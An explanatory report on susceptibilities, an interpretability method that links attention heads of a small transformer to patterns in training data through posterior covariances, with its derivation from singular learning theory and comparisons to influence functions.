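# Susceptibilities: linking the components of a neural network to patterns in its training data

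## Trained networks, posterior distributions and loss landscapes

Susceptibilities are measurements that connect the parts of a trained neural network with patterns in its training data. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the function predicts a body of examples well. A susceptibility measures how one chosen part of the network would respond if the examples shifted slightly towards some pattern, such as legal text or computer code. Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced this use of the idea at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, in *Structural Inference* (2025). The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

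The method belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained networks. It is used to study which parts of a network go with which regularities in the training data. Looking at the weights is not enough to determine this. The small language model that Baker and colleagues studied has about three million weights, which have no labels and no record of which training examples changed them or how. Many other sets of weights would also compute exactly the same function.

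Hoogland (2025) points out in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that two networks can reach the same score on the training data by different means. Even networks that behave identically on that data can behave differently on new data. Researchers who use susceptibilities therefore study how changing the weights affects the score.

### Language models and their loss

Most of this work concerns language models, which are networks that predict text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. The model in *Structural Inference* has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens $x$, called the context, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the actual next token is $y$, the loss at that position is $-\log p(y|x,w)$, where $w$ denotes the model's weights. The loss is zero if the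 model gave $y$ a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 1/100.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the context and updates these lists layer by layer. Within each layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes proportions over that position and the earlier ones, then brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Each head has its own block of weights, which makes it a convenient unit of study. Baker and colleagues used a transformer with two layers of eight heads each, without the MLP layers that full-size models also contain.

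People can describe what some heads do. For example, an induction head continues repetitions. If "Prior Art" has occurred in a text and "Prior" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Art". This example pairs a pattern in the data, repetition, with a part of the network, one head. Susceptibilities are meant to find such pairings without anyone specifying in advance what the head does. Such a part is called a component, which can be any chosen subset of the weights.

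Averaging the loss over text gives a score for the whole network, and the average comes in two versions. The population loss is the average over the data distribution $q$, the source from which all the text comes:

$$L(w) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,\log p(y|x,w).$$

Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has $q$ itself. What researchers have is a sample of $n$ examples, and the average over the sample is the empirical loss:

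$$L_n(w) = \frac{\ell_1(w)+\ell_2(w)+\dots+\ell_n(w)}{n},$$

where $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on example number $i$.

In the loss landscape, each setting of the weights is a point on a map and the loss is its altitude, but the map has millions of dimensions instead of two. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves downhill in small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. The point where training stops is $w^*$, the trained network.

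### A distribution over weights

Bayesian statistics does not pick out a single point. It spreads probability over all settings of the weights, starting from a prior $\pi(w)$ and multiplying it by the probability that each setting gave to the data. For $n$ independent examples that probability is exactly $\exp(-nL_n(w))$, because the loss is a negative logarithm. The result, after rescaling so that the total is one, is the posterior distribution. The theory of susceptibilities uses a slightly more general form, the tempered posterior:

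$$p(w) \propto \exp\{-n\beta L(w)\}\,\pi(w).$$

The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain the parallel with statistical mechanics in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*. The probability of a physical system being in a given state falls exponentially with the state's energy, and here loss takes the place of energy. A smaller $\beta$ corresponds to a hotter system, so the distribution spreads further into settings with high loss. With $\beta=1$ and the empirical loss $L_n$ in place of $L$, the formula is Bayes' theorem again.

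If two settings have the same prior probability and their losses differ by 0.01, the worse setting has about 37 per cent of the better one's probability density when $n\beta$ is 100, and about 0.005 per cent when $n\beta$ is 1,000. The product $n\beta$ therefore determines how sharply the density falls as loss increases.

Training yields one network, but Hoogland and his colleagues study a distribution over networks, partly because a theory of stochastic gradient descent is hard to come by. They treat training as if it were an idealised Bayesian process, then check the resulting predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way. In Filan's November 2024 interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland concedes that this leaves a gap between the theory and ordinary training, and describes much of the research as finding out how far the Bayesian predictions carry over.

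The posterior can also be justified as a measuring instrument, which may be good or bad whether or not gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. The loss at a single point gives no information about the loss nearby. If small changes to one head's weights raise the loss steeply, the network's predictions depend on that head having nearly its current weights, but they don't if the loss barely changes. Sampling from a posterior confined to the neighbourhood of $w^*$ tries out such changes systematically, and rarely selects those that raise the loss a lot.

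Baker and colleagues confine the posterior in just this way, partly because sampling from the whole of it is computationally infeasible. They replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained network:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The second term pulls the weights back towards $w^*$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of this pull. The resulting distribution is called the local posterior. Researchers draw approximate samples from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes noisy gradient steps.

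### Flat directions and the learning coefficient

What such samples reveal depends on the shape of the landscape near $w^*$. The usual description of that shape is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In the textbook case the loss near its minimum is a bowl that curves upwards every way one goes. With suitable coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_d$ measured from the minimum, one for each of the $d$ weights,

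$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i u_i^2,$$

where the $h_i$ are the curvatures, all positive. If the posterior is concentrated enough for this approximation to hold and the prior is roughly constant there, it is a bell curve in each direction with variance $1/(n\beta h_i)$, narrow where the bowl is steep and wide where it is shallow. The average extra loss from direction $i$ is then $\frac{1}{2}h_i \times 1/(n\beta h_i) = 1/(2n\beta)$. The curvature has cancelled, so every direction costs the same. Summing over all $d$ directions and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $d/2$. This number is the effective dimension of the model, and it also appears in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models of different size.

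Neural networks do not fit this picture. For example, a toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, might have output $abx$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged. If the best value of the product is 1, the loss is at its minimum everywhere on the curve $ab=1$, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the curve. This makes the Hessian degenerate, meaning that it has no inverse, and any formula that needs the inverse fails. The toy network has an effective dimension of 1/2, compared with 1 for a two-weight model whose minimum is not degenerate. Large networks have many flat directions, and others in which the loss rises more slowly than in a quadratic bowl.

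The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models like these. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to the weights, has no flat directions anywhere. All other models are singular. For singular models, Watanabe replaced $d/2$ with the learning coefficient, which depends on both the model and the data distribution.

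Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, gave it a local form that applies to one trained network. Choose a small tolerance $\epsilon$ and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume shrinks as a power of it,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. For a regular model it equals $d/2$.

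Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two landscapes over two weights. The bowl $w_1^2+w_2^2$ has an LLC of 1, and the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, which is zero along both axes, has an LLC of 1/4. Making a small tolerance sixteen times stricter shrinks the volume of acceptable settings by a factor of sixteen in the bowl, but only by about half in the second landscape. A low LLC thus means that many nearby settings do almost as well, so specifying one of them takes less information. The LLC is the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

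The LLC counts as a measure of complexity because of how it affects the posterior. At $\beta=1$, the negative logarithm of the probability mass around a minimum (before rescaling the total to one) is approximately $nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$, which physicists call a free energy. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Suppose a simple solution has an LLC of 10, and a complex one has an LLC of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.02. By this approximation, the simple solution has more of the probability until the sample reaches about 20,000 examples, after which the complex one has more. Whether gradient descent makes the same trade-off is an empirical question.

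### Estimating the coefficient

No one can measure volumes directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from losses instead:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\langle L_n(w)\rangle - L_n(w^*)\right],$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over the local posterior, and $\beta$ is set to $1/\log n$. This is the calculation that gave $d/2$ for the bowl, applied without assuming that there is a bowl.

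Suppose $n$ is 10,000, so that $\beta$ is about 0.109 and $n\beta$ is about 1,086. The trained network has a loss of 3.00, and the sampled networks around it have an average loss of 3.05. The estimate is $1{,}086\times 0.05$, or about 54. A regular model with about 109 weights would have the same value.

One good test of learning coefficient estimates uses deep linear networks, because mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients for them. These networks are stacks of layers that only multiply (the toy network $abx$ is the smallest example). Lau and colleagues found that the estimates matched the theoretical values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. This is a real success, although the overall function of these networks is trivial.

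The true values are unknown for transformers, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) say in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that they cannot guarantee their estimates are accurate. They are more confident in the ordering, so a head with a higher estimate than another probably has the higher coefficient. They also note that the estimator assumes $w^*$ is a local minimum of the population loss, which is hard to verify and unlikely in the middle of training.

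Scale is a further difficulty, because the theoretical LLC describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, while any measurement covers a neighbourhood of definite size. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that someone has to choose that size, and that the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the coefficients at the points inside it. A wide neighbourhood can therefore take its coefficient from a flatter point some distance from the network under study. In the estimator of Lau and colleagues, the Gaussian pull stands in for the boundary of the neighbourhood, so the estimate depends on the choice of $\gamma$.

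### From one number to a table

The LLC is a single number for a whole network, so it does little to distinguish the network's parts. Wang and colleagues refined it by sampling the weights of one component while keeping all others at their trained values, and by computing the loss on a different body of text, such as code. Each head then has its own coefficient for each kind of data, and in a two-layer transformer these refined LLCs separated heads with different functions. Susceptibilities build on this by measuring how such a quantity begins to change when the data shift slightly. Baker and colleagues describe a component's susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the learning coefficient.

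Watanabe defined the learning coefficient in 2001. In Filan's interview, Hoogland credits Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, with the programme of applying the theory to AI alignment. The LLC paper appeared in August 2023, and Timaeus dates its founding to October of that year. The refined LLC followed in October 2024. The first susceptibilities paper came out in April 2025, and Baker and colleagues presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. *Towards Spectroscopy*, a paper by Gordon, Murfet and colleagues at the ICML conference the same year, extended the method by grouping tokens according to their susceptibilities. The same few people worked on nearly all of these papers, so much of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own method.

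That method relies mainly on two ideas from ordinary statistics. The first is covariance, which measures whether two quantities vary together. It is the average, over a set of samples, of the product of the two quantities' deviations from their own averages. Covariance is positive if the quantities tend to be high together and low together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if there is no such tendency. Susceptibilities are covariances over the posterior, so they remain well defined when the Hessian has no inverse.

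Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to show what a covariance can reveal. The magnet is a 20-by-20 grid of spins, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours tend to align. A wall with a single gap divides the grid into two halves. At moderate temperatures, the covariance between one spin in the left half and the total of that half was more than 25 times its covariance with the total of the right half, so one could tell from the covariances which side of the wall the spin was on. Near the critical temperature, where long-range order sets in, alignment spread through the gap and the ratio fell towards one, even though the wall was unchanged. Researchers also have to choose a temperature when they measure a neural network, and their choice may affect how much of its structure they see.

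The other tool is principal component analysis (PCA), a way of summarising a large table. Suppose each row is a token in its context, each column is an attention head, and the entries are susceptibilities. With sixteen heads, each row is a point in sixteen-dimensional space. PCA finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is a weighted combination of heads, and the weights are called its loadings. If the susceptibilities of two heads always rise and fall together, a single direction captures both.

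Baker and colleagues interpret the positions of tokens along these directions as patterns in the data, and the loadings as structures in the model. This interpretation needs evidence from outside the table, because PCA returns directions for any table of numbers, even one of pure noise.

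## Definition: how a component responds to a change in the data

Each entry in such a table is a susceptibility. A small hypothetical change in the training data alters the posterior over weights, and with it the average of any quantity that depends on the weights. The susceptibility is the rate at which that average changes as the data changes.

### Mixing in other data

Let $q$ be the training distribution and $q'$ some other distribution, the probe. Baker and colleagues trained their model on text from the Pile, a large collection drawn from many sources, and used parts of the Pile as probes, among them patents, legal opinions and computer code. The mixture

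$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

takes a fraction $h$ of its examples from the probe and the rest from the training distribution. At $h=0$ nothing has changed, and at $h=0.1$ one example in ten comes from the probe.

The loss is an average over the data, so mixing the data also mixes the losses. If $L'(w)$ is the population loss on the probe, the loss on the mixture is

$$L^h(w) = (1-h)\,L(w) + h\,L'(w) = L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w), \qquad \Delta L(w) = L'(w)-L(w).$$

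For example, a network with a loss of 3.0 on the training distribution and 2.4 on code has $\Delta L=-0.6$, and its loss on a mixture with $h=0.1$ is 2.94. The value of $\Delta L$ varies with the setting of the weights, and the method depends on this variation.

Putting the new loss into the posterior gives

$$p_h(w) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\exp\{-n\beta L^h(w)\}\,\pi(w),$$

where $Z(h)$ is the number that makes the total probability one. Elliott and Murfet explain why the definition uses the population loss and not the empirical one. The population loss changes smoothly as the distribution changes, while the empirical loss belongs to one fixed list of examples and offers no $h$ to vary. The name of this posterior differs between papers. Baker and colleagues call it annealed, while Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call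 it quenched, but they mean the same formula.

An observable $\phi(w)$ is any real-valued quantity computed from the weights. Write $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ for its average over $p_h$, and $\langle\phi\rangle$ for its average when $h=0$. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to the probe is

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

A small shift $h$ therefore changes the average by about $n\beta h\chi$. The factor $1/(n\beta)$ is a convenience that cancels the factor of $n\beta$ the derivative always produces.

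This definition compares two posteriors rather than two training runs, so it predicts the result of retraining on the mixture only to the extent that the posterior reflects what training does.

### Why no retraining is needed

As it stands, the definition seems to call for sampling from a new posterior for every probe. A short calculation removes the need. Since the new loss is $L + h\,\Delta L$, shifting the data multiplies the probability of each network by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$ and then rescales the total to one. The new average is therefore a ratio of two averages over the original posterior:

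$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{\langle\phi\,e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}.$$

At $h=0$ the numerator is $\langle\phi\rangle$ and the denominator is 1. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$, so the numerator changes at the rate $-n\beta\,\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$ and the denominator at the rate $-n\beta\,\langle\Delta L\rangle$. By the quotient rule, the derivative of the ratio is $-n\beta$ times the amount by which $\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$ exceeds the product of $\langle\phi\rangle$ and $\langle\Delta L\rangle$. That amount is the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$, and dividing by $n\beta$ leaves

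$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\Delta L].$$

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain the result by picturing the posterior as a cloud of sampled networks. To first order, a shift in the data moves probability from networks with above-average $\Delta L$ to networks with below-average $\Delta L$. If $\phi$ tends to be high where $\Delta L$ is high, the average of $\phi$ falls, which accounts for the minus sign. If the two are uncorrelated, the average does not change.

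Everything on the right-hand side refers to the original posterior, so a researcher can sample networks around the trained one, measure their losses on any probe, and compute a covariance. The researcher can reuse the same networks for another probe by measuring their losses on it.

The identity is an old one that physicists know as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet trace a statistical version to work by Gustafson in 1996 on how posterior averages respond to individual observations. The identity also underlies Bayesian influence functions, which use the loss on one example as the observable. Baker and colleagues' contribution was to apply it to parts of a network, using observables confined to one component.

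Besides mixtures, Hitchcock and colleagues allow any family of distributions $q_h$ that changes smoothly with $h$, and they take the derivative at other values of $h$ as well as at zero. Their first example is a 16-by-16 grid in which each site is occupied with probability $h$, keeping only grids where a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from bottom to top. Here $h$ has a physical meaning, and $\partial L^h/\partial h$ replaces $\Delta L$. When the data have no such parameter, they create one by choosing a physical quantity $\psi(x)$ and setting $q_h(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{h\psi(x)}$, so that raising $h$ makes examples with a high $\psi$ more common. Then $\Delta L(w)$ is itself a covariance, taken over the data, between $\psi$ and the loss of the network with weights $w$.

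Their version of the identity has an extra term of order $1/n$, which appears when the observable also changes with $h$, as the loss on $q_h$ does. The identity is exact for an observable that stays fixed.

### The component loss

The choice of observable decides what a susceptibility is about. To study one component, split the weights into two groups, $w=(u,v)$, where $v$ contains the component's weights and $u$ contains all the others. The trained network is $w^*=(u^*,v^*)$. Baker and colleagues then define the component loss as

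$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u-u^*)\,\big[L(w)-L(w^*)\big].$$

The square bracket is the excess loss, the amount by which the network with weights $w$ does worse than the trained one. The symbol $\delta$ is the Dirac delta, an idealised spike at $u=u^*$. It is zero everywhere else, and integrating it against a function $f(u)$ returns the single value $f(u^*)$. In an average over the posterior, it therefore discards every network in which a weight outside the component has moved:

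$$\langle\phi_C\rangle = \frac{1}{Z}\int \big[L(u^*,v)-L(w^*)\big]\,e^{-n\beta L(u^*,v)}\,\pi(u^*,v)\,dv = \frac{Z_C}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}_C\big[L(u^*,v)-L(w^*)\big].$$

Here $Z$ is the value of $Z(h)$ at $h=0$, $\mathbb{E}_C$ is the average over a posterior in which only the component's weights vary, and $Z_C$ is the constant that normalises that posterior. A draw from the full posterior practically never has $u$ equal to $u^*$, so researchers hold $u$ fixed and sample $v$ alone. The delta function does not restrict the separate average $\langle\Delta L\rangle$ in the covariance, which still runs over networks in which all the weights vary, so estimating a component's susceptibility takes two sets of samples.

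Elliott and Murfet point out that practical estimates omit the ratio $Z_C/Z$, which nobody computes. The ratio is positive and does not depend on the data, so omitting it does not change a susceptibility's sign or the pattern of a component's values across tokens. But the ratio differs between components, so the raw sizes of two heads' susceptibilities are not comparable.

Multiplying $\mathbb{E}_C[L(u^*,v)-L(w^*)]$ by $n\beta$ gives the refined LLC of the component, so the average of $\phi_C$ is a learning coefficient up to a constant factor. The susceptibility is the rate at which that average changes, which is why it is described as a kind of rate of change of the learning coefficient.

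This description is loose, though. When the data shift, the refined LLC changes both because the posterior moves and because the excess loss of each sampled network is now measured on the mixture. A susceptibility includes only the first effect, because $\phi_C$ keeps the original loss. Baker and colleagues derive the link by letting the loss in the observable change with $h$ too, and they claim only that the two quantities are related.

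The two effects can cancel, as they do in a model with a single weight $v$, a training loss of $L=v^2/2$ and a probe loss of $L'=v^2$. Mixing in the probe loss makes the combined loss steeper, so the posterior narrows and the average of the original loss falls. The susceptibility is $-1/(2(n\beta)^2)$. But the learning coefficient of a quadratic loss in one weight is 1/2 regardless of steepness, so the coefficient's rate of change is zero.

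### One token at a time

The narrowest possible probe puts all its probability on one token $y$ in one context $x$. The loss on that probe is just $\ell_{xy}(w)=-\log p(y|x,w)$, so $\Delta L$ becomes $\ell_{xy}-L$, the token's loss minus the average loss of the same network. Call this the token's centred loss. The per-token susceptibility of component $C$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big].$$

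A susceptibility is defined for a token in its context, and the context can change the sign. For one attention head in the first layer of their model, Baker and colleagues found that the values for the token "to" in scientific papers formed two clusters, a positive one where "to" was an ordinary English word and a negative one where it was part of a typesetting command for a mathematical symbol.

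Per-token susceptibilities contain all the information needed for larger probes. The loss on any $q'$ is the average of $\ell_{xy}$ over tokens and contexts drawn from $q'$, and the covariance of $\phi_C$ with an average is the average of the separate covariances. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{q'}\big[\chi^C_{xy}\big] = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\mathbb{E}_{q'}[\ell_{xy}]-L\big] = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;L'-L\big] = \chi.$$

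Averaging the per-token values over a large sample of legal text gives the component's response to legal text in general. Averaging only the values for citations, or for the first word of each sentence, gives the response to those tokens without running the model again. If $q'$ is the training distribution itself, then $L'=L$ and the per-token values average to zero.

Baker and colleagues checked this property in their estimates by measuring each head's response to each dataset directly and comparing it with the average of the per-token values. The correlation was 0.958. The direct measurements used a probe with only one-tenth new data, because the trained network may be far from a minimum of the loss on a very different dataset. With that proportion, the per-token averages should be ten times as large as the direct measurements, and the fitted slope was 9.79. Since the property follows from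 algebra, the agreement is evidence about the quality of the sampling, not about whether the values mean anything.

Susceptibilities can be arranged in a table with tokens as rows and heads as columns, which Baker and colleagues call the response matrix. The rows can also stand for whole datasets. *Patterning* (2026) calls the values for one token across all the components its susceptibility vector. A column is the profile of one head across all the tokens. Elliott and Murfet use the same matrix with rows and columns swapped.

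The other side of the matrix can list things other than components. Wang, Donoway and Murfet studied a reward model, a network that scores answers according to human preferences, and used its losses on different parts of a benchmark as the observables. Each entry in their matrix estimates how the average loss on one part of the benchmark would change if one training example were given more weight. A positive entry means that the loss would rise.

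### An example with three sampled networks

A small example shows where the signs come from. Suppose that sampling the weights of one head produces three equally probable networks. The first is as good as the trained network, and the other two are slightly worse. To keep the arithmetic short, the example takes every average over these three networks, even the average that properly needs the second set of samples.

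| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Centred loss of token A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Centred loss of token B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The excess losses deviate from their average by $-0.02$, $0$ and $0.02$. Token A's losses deviate by $-0.2$, $0$ and $0.2$. The products of these deviations are 0.004, 0 and 0.004, so the covariance is $0.008/3$, or about 0.0027, and

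$$\chi_A \approx -0.0027.$$

Token B's losses deviate by $0.1$, $0$ and $-0.1$. The products are $-0.002$, $0$ and $-0.002$, the covariance is about $-0.0013$, and

$$\chi_B \approx +0.0013.$$

Changes to the head that make the model worse overall also worsen its prediction of token A, but they improve its prediction of token B.

These three networks are also enough to test the covariance identity. With $n\beta = 30$, the value that Baker and colleagues used, shifting a fraction $h = 0.1$ of the data to token A multiplies the probabilities of the three networks by factors in the ratio 1 to 0.55 to 0.30. Their average excess loss falls from 0.0200 to 0.0124, a change of $-0.0076$. The first-order estimate, $n\beta h\chi_A$, is $-0.0080$. The two differ slightly because the shift is not infinitesimal. With $h = 0.01$, both figures are $-0.0008$.

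### Expression and suppression

Baker and colleagues call negative susceptibility "expression", meaning that the head appears to support the token in that context, and positive susceptibility "suppression", meaning that the head appears to oppose the token, perhaps by favouring a different continuation. Support has a negative sign because more data like token A would make the posterior favour settings of the head with low excess loss, which would lower the average of $\phi_C$.

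*Structural Inference* writes the susceptibility as minus a covariance plus a term that is the same for every token, and it defines $\psi$ as the covariance without the minus sign. But the table of signs that follows is correct only if $\psi$ includes the minus sign. Taken literally, the definition would swap expression and suppression. This report follows the convention in the example and includes the minus sign in $\chi$, so negative always means expression.

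The labels apply to standardised values, so the sign of a value depends on the other tokens in the matrix. For each component, Baker and colleagues subtract the mean over all the tokens, which removes the term that every token shares. They also standardise the columns before looking for patterns with PCA. If the mean for the head in the example were $-0.0040$, token A's value of $-0.0027$ would become $+0.0013$ and count as suppression.

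The sign is also limited as evidence of how the network works, because it records only a correlation. When the component's weights move at random, the loss on this token tends to move with the overall loss or against it. Nobody has traced a computation from the head to the prediction. A head in the first layer could show expression for a token only because a head in the second layer relies on its output. Baker and colleagues offer expression and suppression as an interpretation that would make sense if the component helps predict the token or opposes that prediction.

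Other measurements do not simply confirm that interpretation. Researchers often test what a head does by ablation, setting its output to zero and recording how much the loss on each token rises. If expression meant that a token depends on the head in this sense, the loss should rise most on tokens with strongly negative susceptibility. Baker and colleagues compared the two measures for two heads on two datasets and found almost no correlation. They conclude that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. That is fair, because ablation removes the head altogether while susceptibilities come from small changes around its trained weights, so the two could well differ. But the result also means that one cannot predict from an expression label what removing the head would do. They also found no simple relation in a preliminary comparison with neurons that other researchers had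 identified as promoting or suppressing particular tokens.

The size of a susceptibility needs as much care to interpret as its sign. The scale of $h$ is arbitrary, so a probe can be made stronger or weaker without changing the pattern it represents. Replacing a probe of pure computer code with one that is half code and half ordinary training data halves $\Delta L$ for every network, and therefore halves every susceptibility. Datasets also differ in strength, because some are much further from the training distribution than others. A head with a susceptibility of 0.04 for legal text and 0.01 for patents is therefore not necessarily four times as sensitive to legal language, and Baker and colleagues warn against comparing magnitudes across datasets for this reason. Comparisons between heads have a separate problem, the missing ratio $Z_C/Z$. Elliott and Murfet show that dividing each component's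 values by their standard deviation across tokens cancels this ratio exactly, so the profiles of two heads can be compared even though their raw sizes cannot.

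## Theory: what the measurement can detect

The covariance formula applies to any network and any probe, but it does not show which features of the loss landscape make a susceptibility large or small. Elliott and Murfet study this question in the simplest case, a bowl-shaped minimum, where the covariance has an explicit approximation. Large neural networks rarely have such minima, so the approximation is only a guide to their behavior.

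### Slopes and flat directions

Write $t$ for $n\beta$. Suppose that $w^*$ is the only minimum of $L$ and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, so that the Hessian $H$ has an inverse. For large $t$ the posterior is close to a Gaussian centred on $w^*$ with covariance matrix $H^{-1}/t$. Within such a narrow region a smooth observable is almost linear, so only its slopes matter. Let $D\phi$ be the gradient of $\phi$ at $w^*$, which lists its slopes in all directions. The covariance of two observables is then

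$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\psi] = \frac{1}{t}\,D\phi^{\top}H^{-1}D\psi + O(1/t^2),$$

where $O(1/t^2)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $1/t^2$. The formula comes from a Laplace expansion, a standard way to approximate an integral whose value comes mostly from the neighbourhood of one point.

Taking $\psi$ to be $\Delta L$ gives the susceptibility:

$$\chi \approx -\frac{1}{t}\,D\phi^{\top}H^{-1}D\Delta L.$$

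Apart from the factor $1/t$, the right-hand side is the classical influence function, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. (The covariance itself has the opposite sign.) The influence function describes how the best-fitting network changes with the data. When the loss becomes $L+h\,\Delta L$, its minimum moves to where the new gradient is zero, a displacement of $-h\,H^{-1}D\Delta L$ to first order. Multiplying this displacement by the slopes of $\phi$ gives the change in $\phi$, and dividing by $h$ gives the influence function. So at a bowl-shaped minimum with large $t$, the posterior average of $\phi$ responds to the data in the same way as the value of $\phi$ at the minimum.

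With coordinates $u_i$ along the principal directions of the bowl and curvatures $h_i$, the covariance is a sum with one term per direction:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\psi]\approx\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \frac{1}{h_i}\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial u_i}\,\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial u_i}.$$

Suppose both observables have a slope of 1 in two directions, one with curvature 100 and the other with curvature 1. At $t=100$, the steep direction contributes 0.0001 to their covariance and the flat one contributes 0.01. The flat direction dominates because the posterior spreads furthest where the loss rises most slowly. A token therefore has a large covariance with an observable when the network can change its prediction of that token without raising the overall loss much, and the observable varies along with that change. If changing the prediction would raise the overall loss steeply, the posterior hardly spreads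 in that direction and the covariance is small.

The Gaussian pull in the local posterior limits this effect. It adds $\gamma/t$ to every curvature, which is 10 with the settings that Baker and colleagues used ($\gamma=300$ and $t=30$). Curvatures of 0.1 and 1 effectively become 10.1 and 11, so the two directions count almost equally. Without the pull, the flatter one would count ten times as much. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore sets a curvature below which the measurement barely distinguishes between directions.

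### Influence between data points

The usual purpose of influence functions in machine learning is to find out which training examples affect a given prediction. The observable is the loss on one data point, the query, and the perturbation gives more weight to one training example. The inverse Hessian is an obstacle even before the question of degeneracy arises, because the Hessian of a network with three million weights has nine trillion entries. Kreer, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), avoid the inverse by using a posterior covariance:

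$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,z') = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}[\ell_{z'},\ell_z].$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the query, and the posterior uses the actual training sample. The value is the rate at which the average loss on $z'$ changes as the weight on $z$ rises. A negative value means that more weight on $z$ improves the prediction of $z'$. Kreer and colleagues report that a version confined to the neighbourhood of one trained network matches the best approximations to the classical influence function and scales better with model size, which makes it usable on networks with billions of weights.

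The same covariances, without the minus sign and the constant, form the loss kernel, which Adam (2025) uses in *The Loss Kernel* to measure similarity between data points. Two data points are similar if small changes to the weights tend to raise or lower their losses together. Adam applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, to map which images the network treats as related.

In both methods, each side of the covariance corresponds to data, so neither method attributes anything to a part of the network. Using a component's loss as the observable makes that attribution possible, but it also makes the leading term of the expansion disappear.

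### Why a loss observable responds differently

The loss on one data point usually has a nonzero gradient at $w^*$, since a network that fits many examples at once is rarely at the best setting for each of them, but the average loss $L$ has zero gradient there because $w^*$ is its minimum. If the observable is the excess loss $K=L-L(w^*)$, then $D\phi$ is zero, and so is the $1/t$ term. Influence functions give the same result, because the response of the average loss is the average of the responses of the individual losses, and the gradients of the individual losses cancel.

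What remains is of order $1/t^2$, and there is a short way to derive it. Raising $t$ multiplies the probability of each network by a factor that depends on its loss, just as shifting the data did in the covariance identity. The same quotient-rule calculation gives, for any observable $f$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}[K,f] = -\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\langle f\rangle_t.$$

Now let $f=\ell_{xy}-L$ be the centred loss of one token. For a network with a single weight, write $H$ and $T$ for the second and third derivatives of $L$ at the minimum, and $g$ and $c$ for the slope and curvature of the token's own loss. The Laplace expansion of the average is

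$$\langle f\rangle_t \approx f(w^*) + \frac{1}{2t}\left[\frac{c-H}{H}-\frac{gT}{H^2}\right],$$

and differentiating it gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}[K,f]\approx\frac{1}{2t^2}\left[\frac{c-H}{H}-\frac{gT}{H^2}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets compares the token's curvature with the average curvature. The second involves $T$, the cubic term of the loss, which measures how lopsided the bowl is. If $T$ is positive, the bowl rises more gently on the side of smaller weights, so the sampled weights lie on that side on average. This shift raises or lowers the loss on any token whose loss slopes along that direction.

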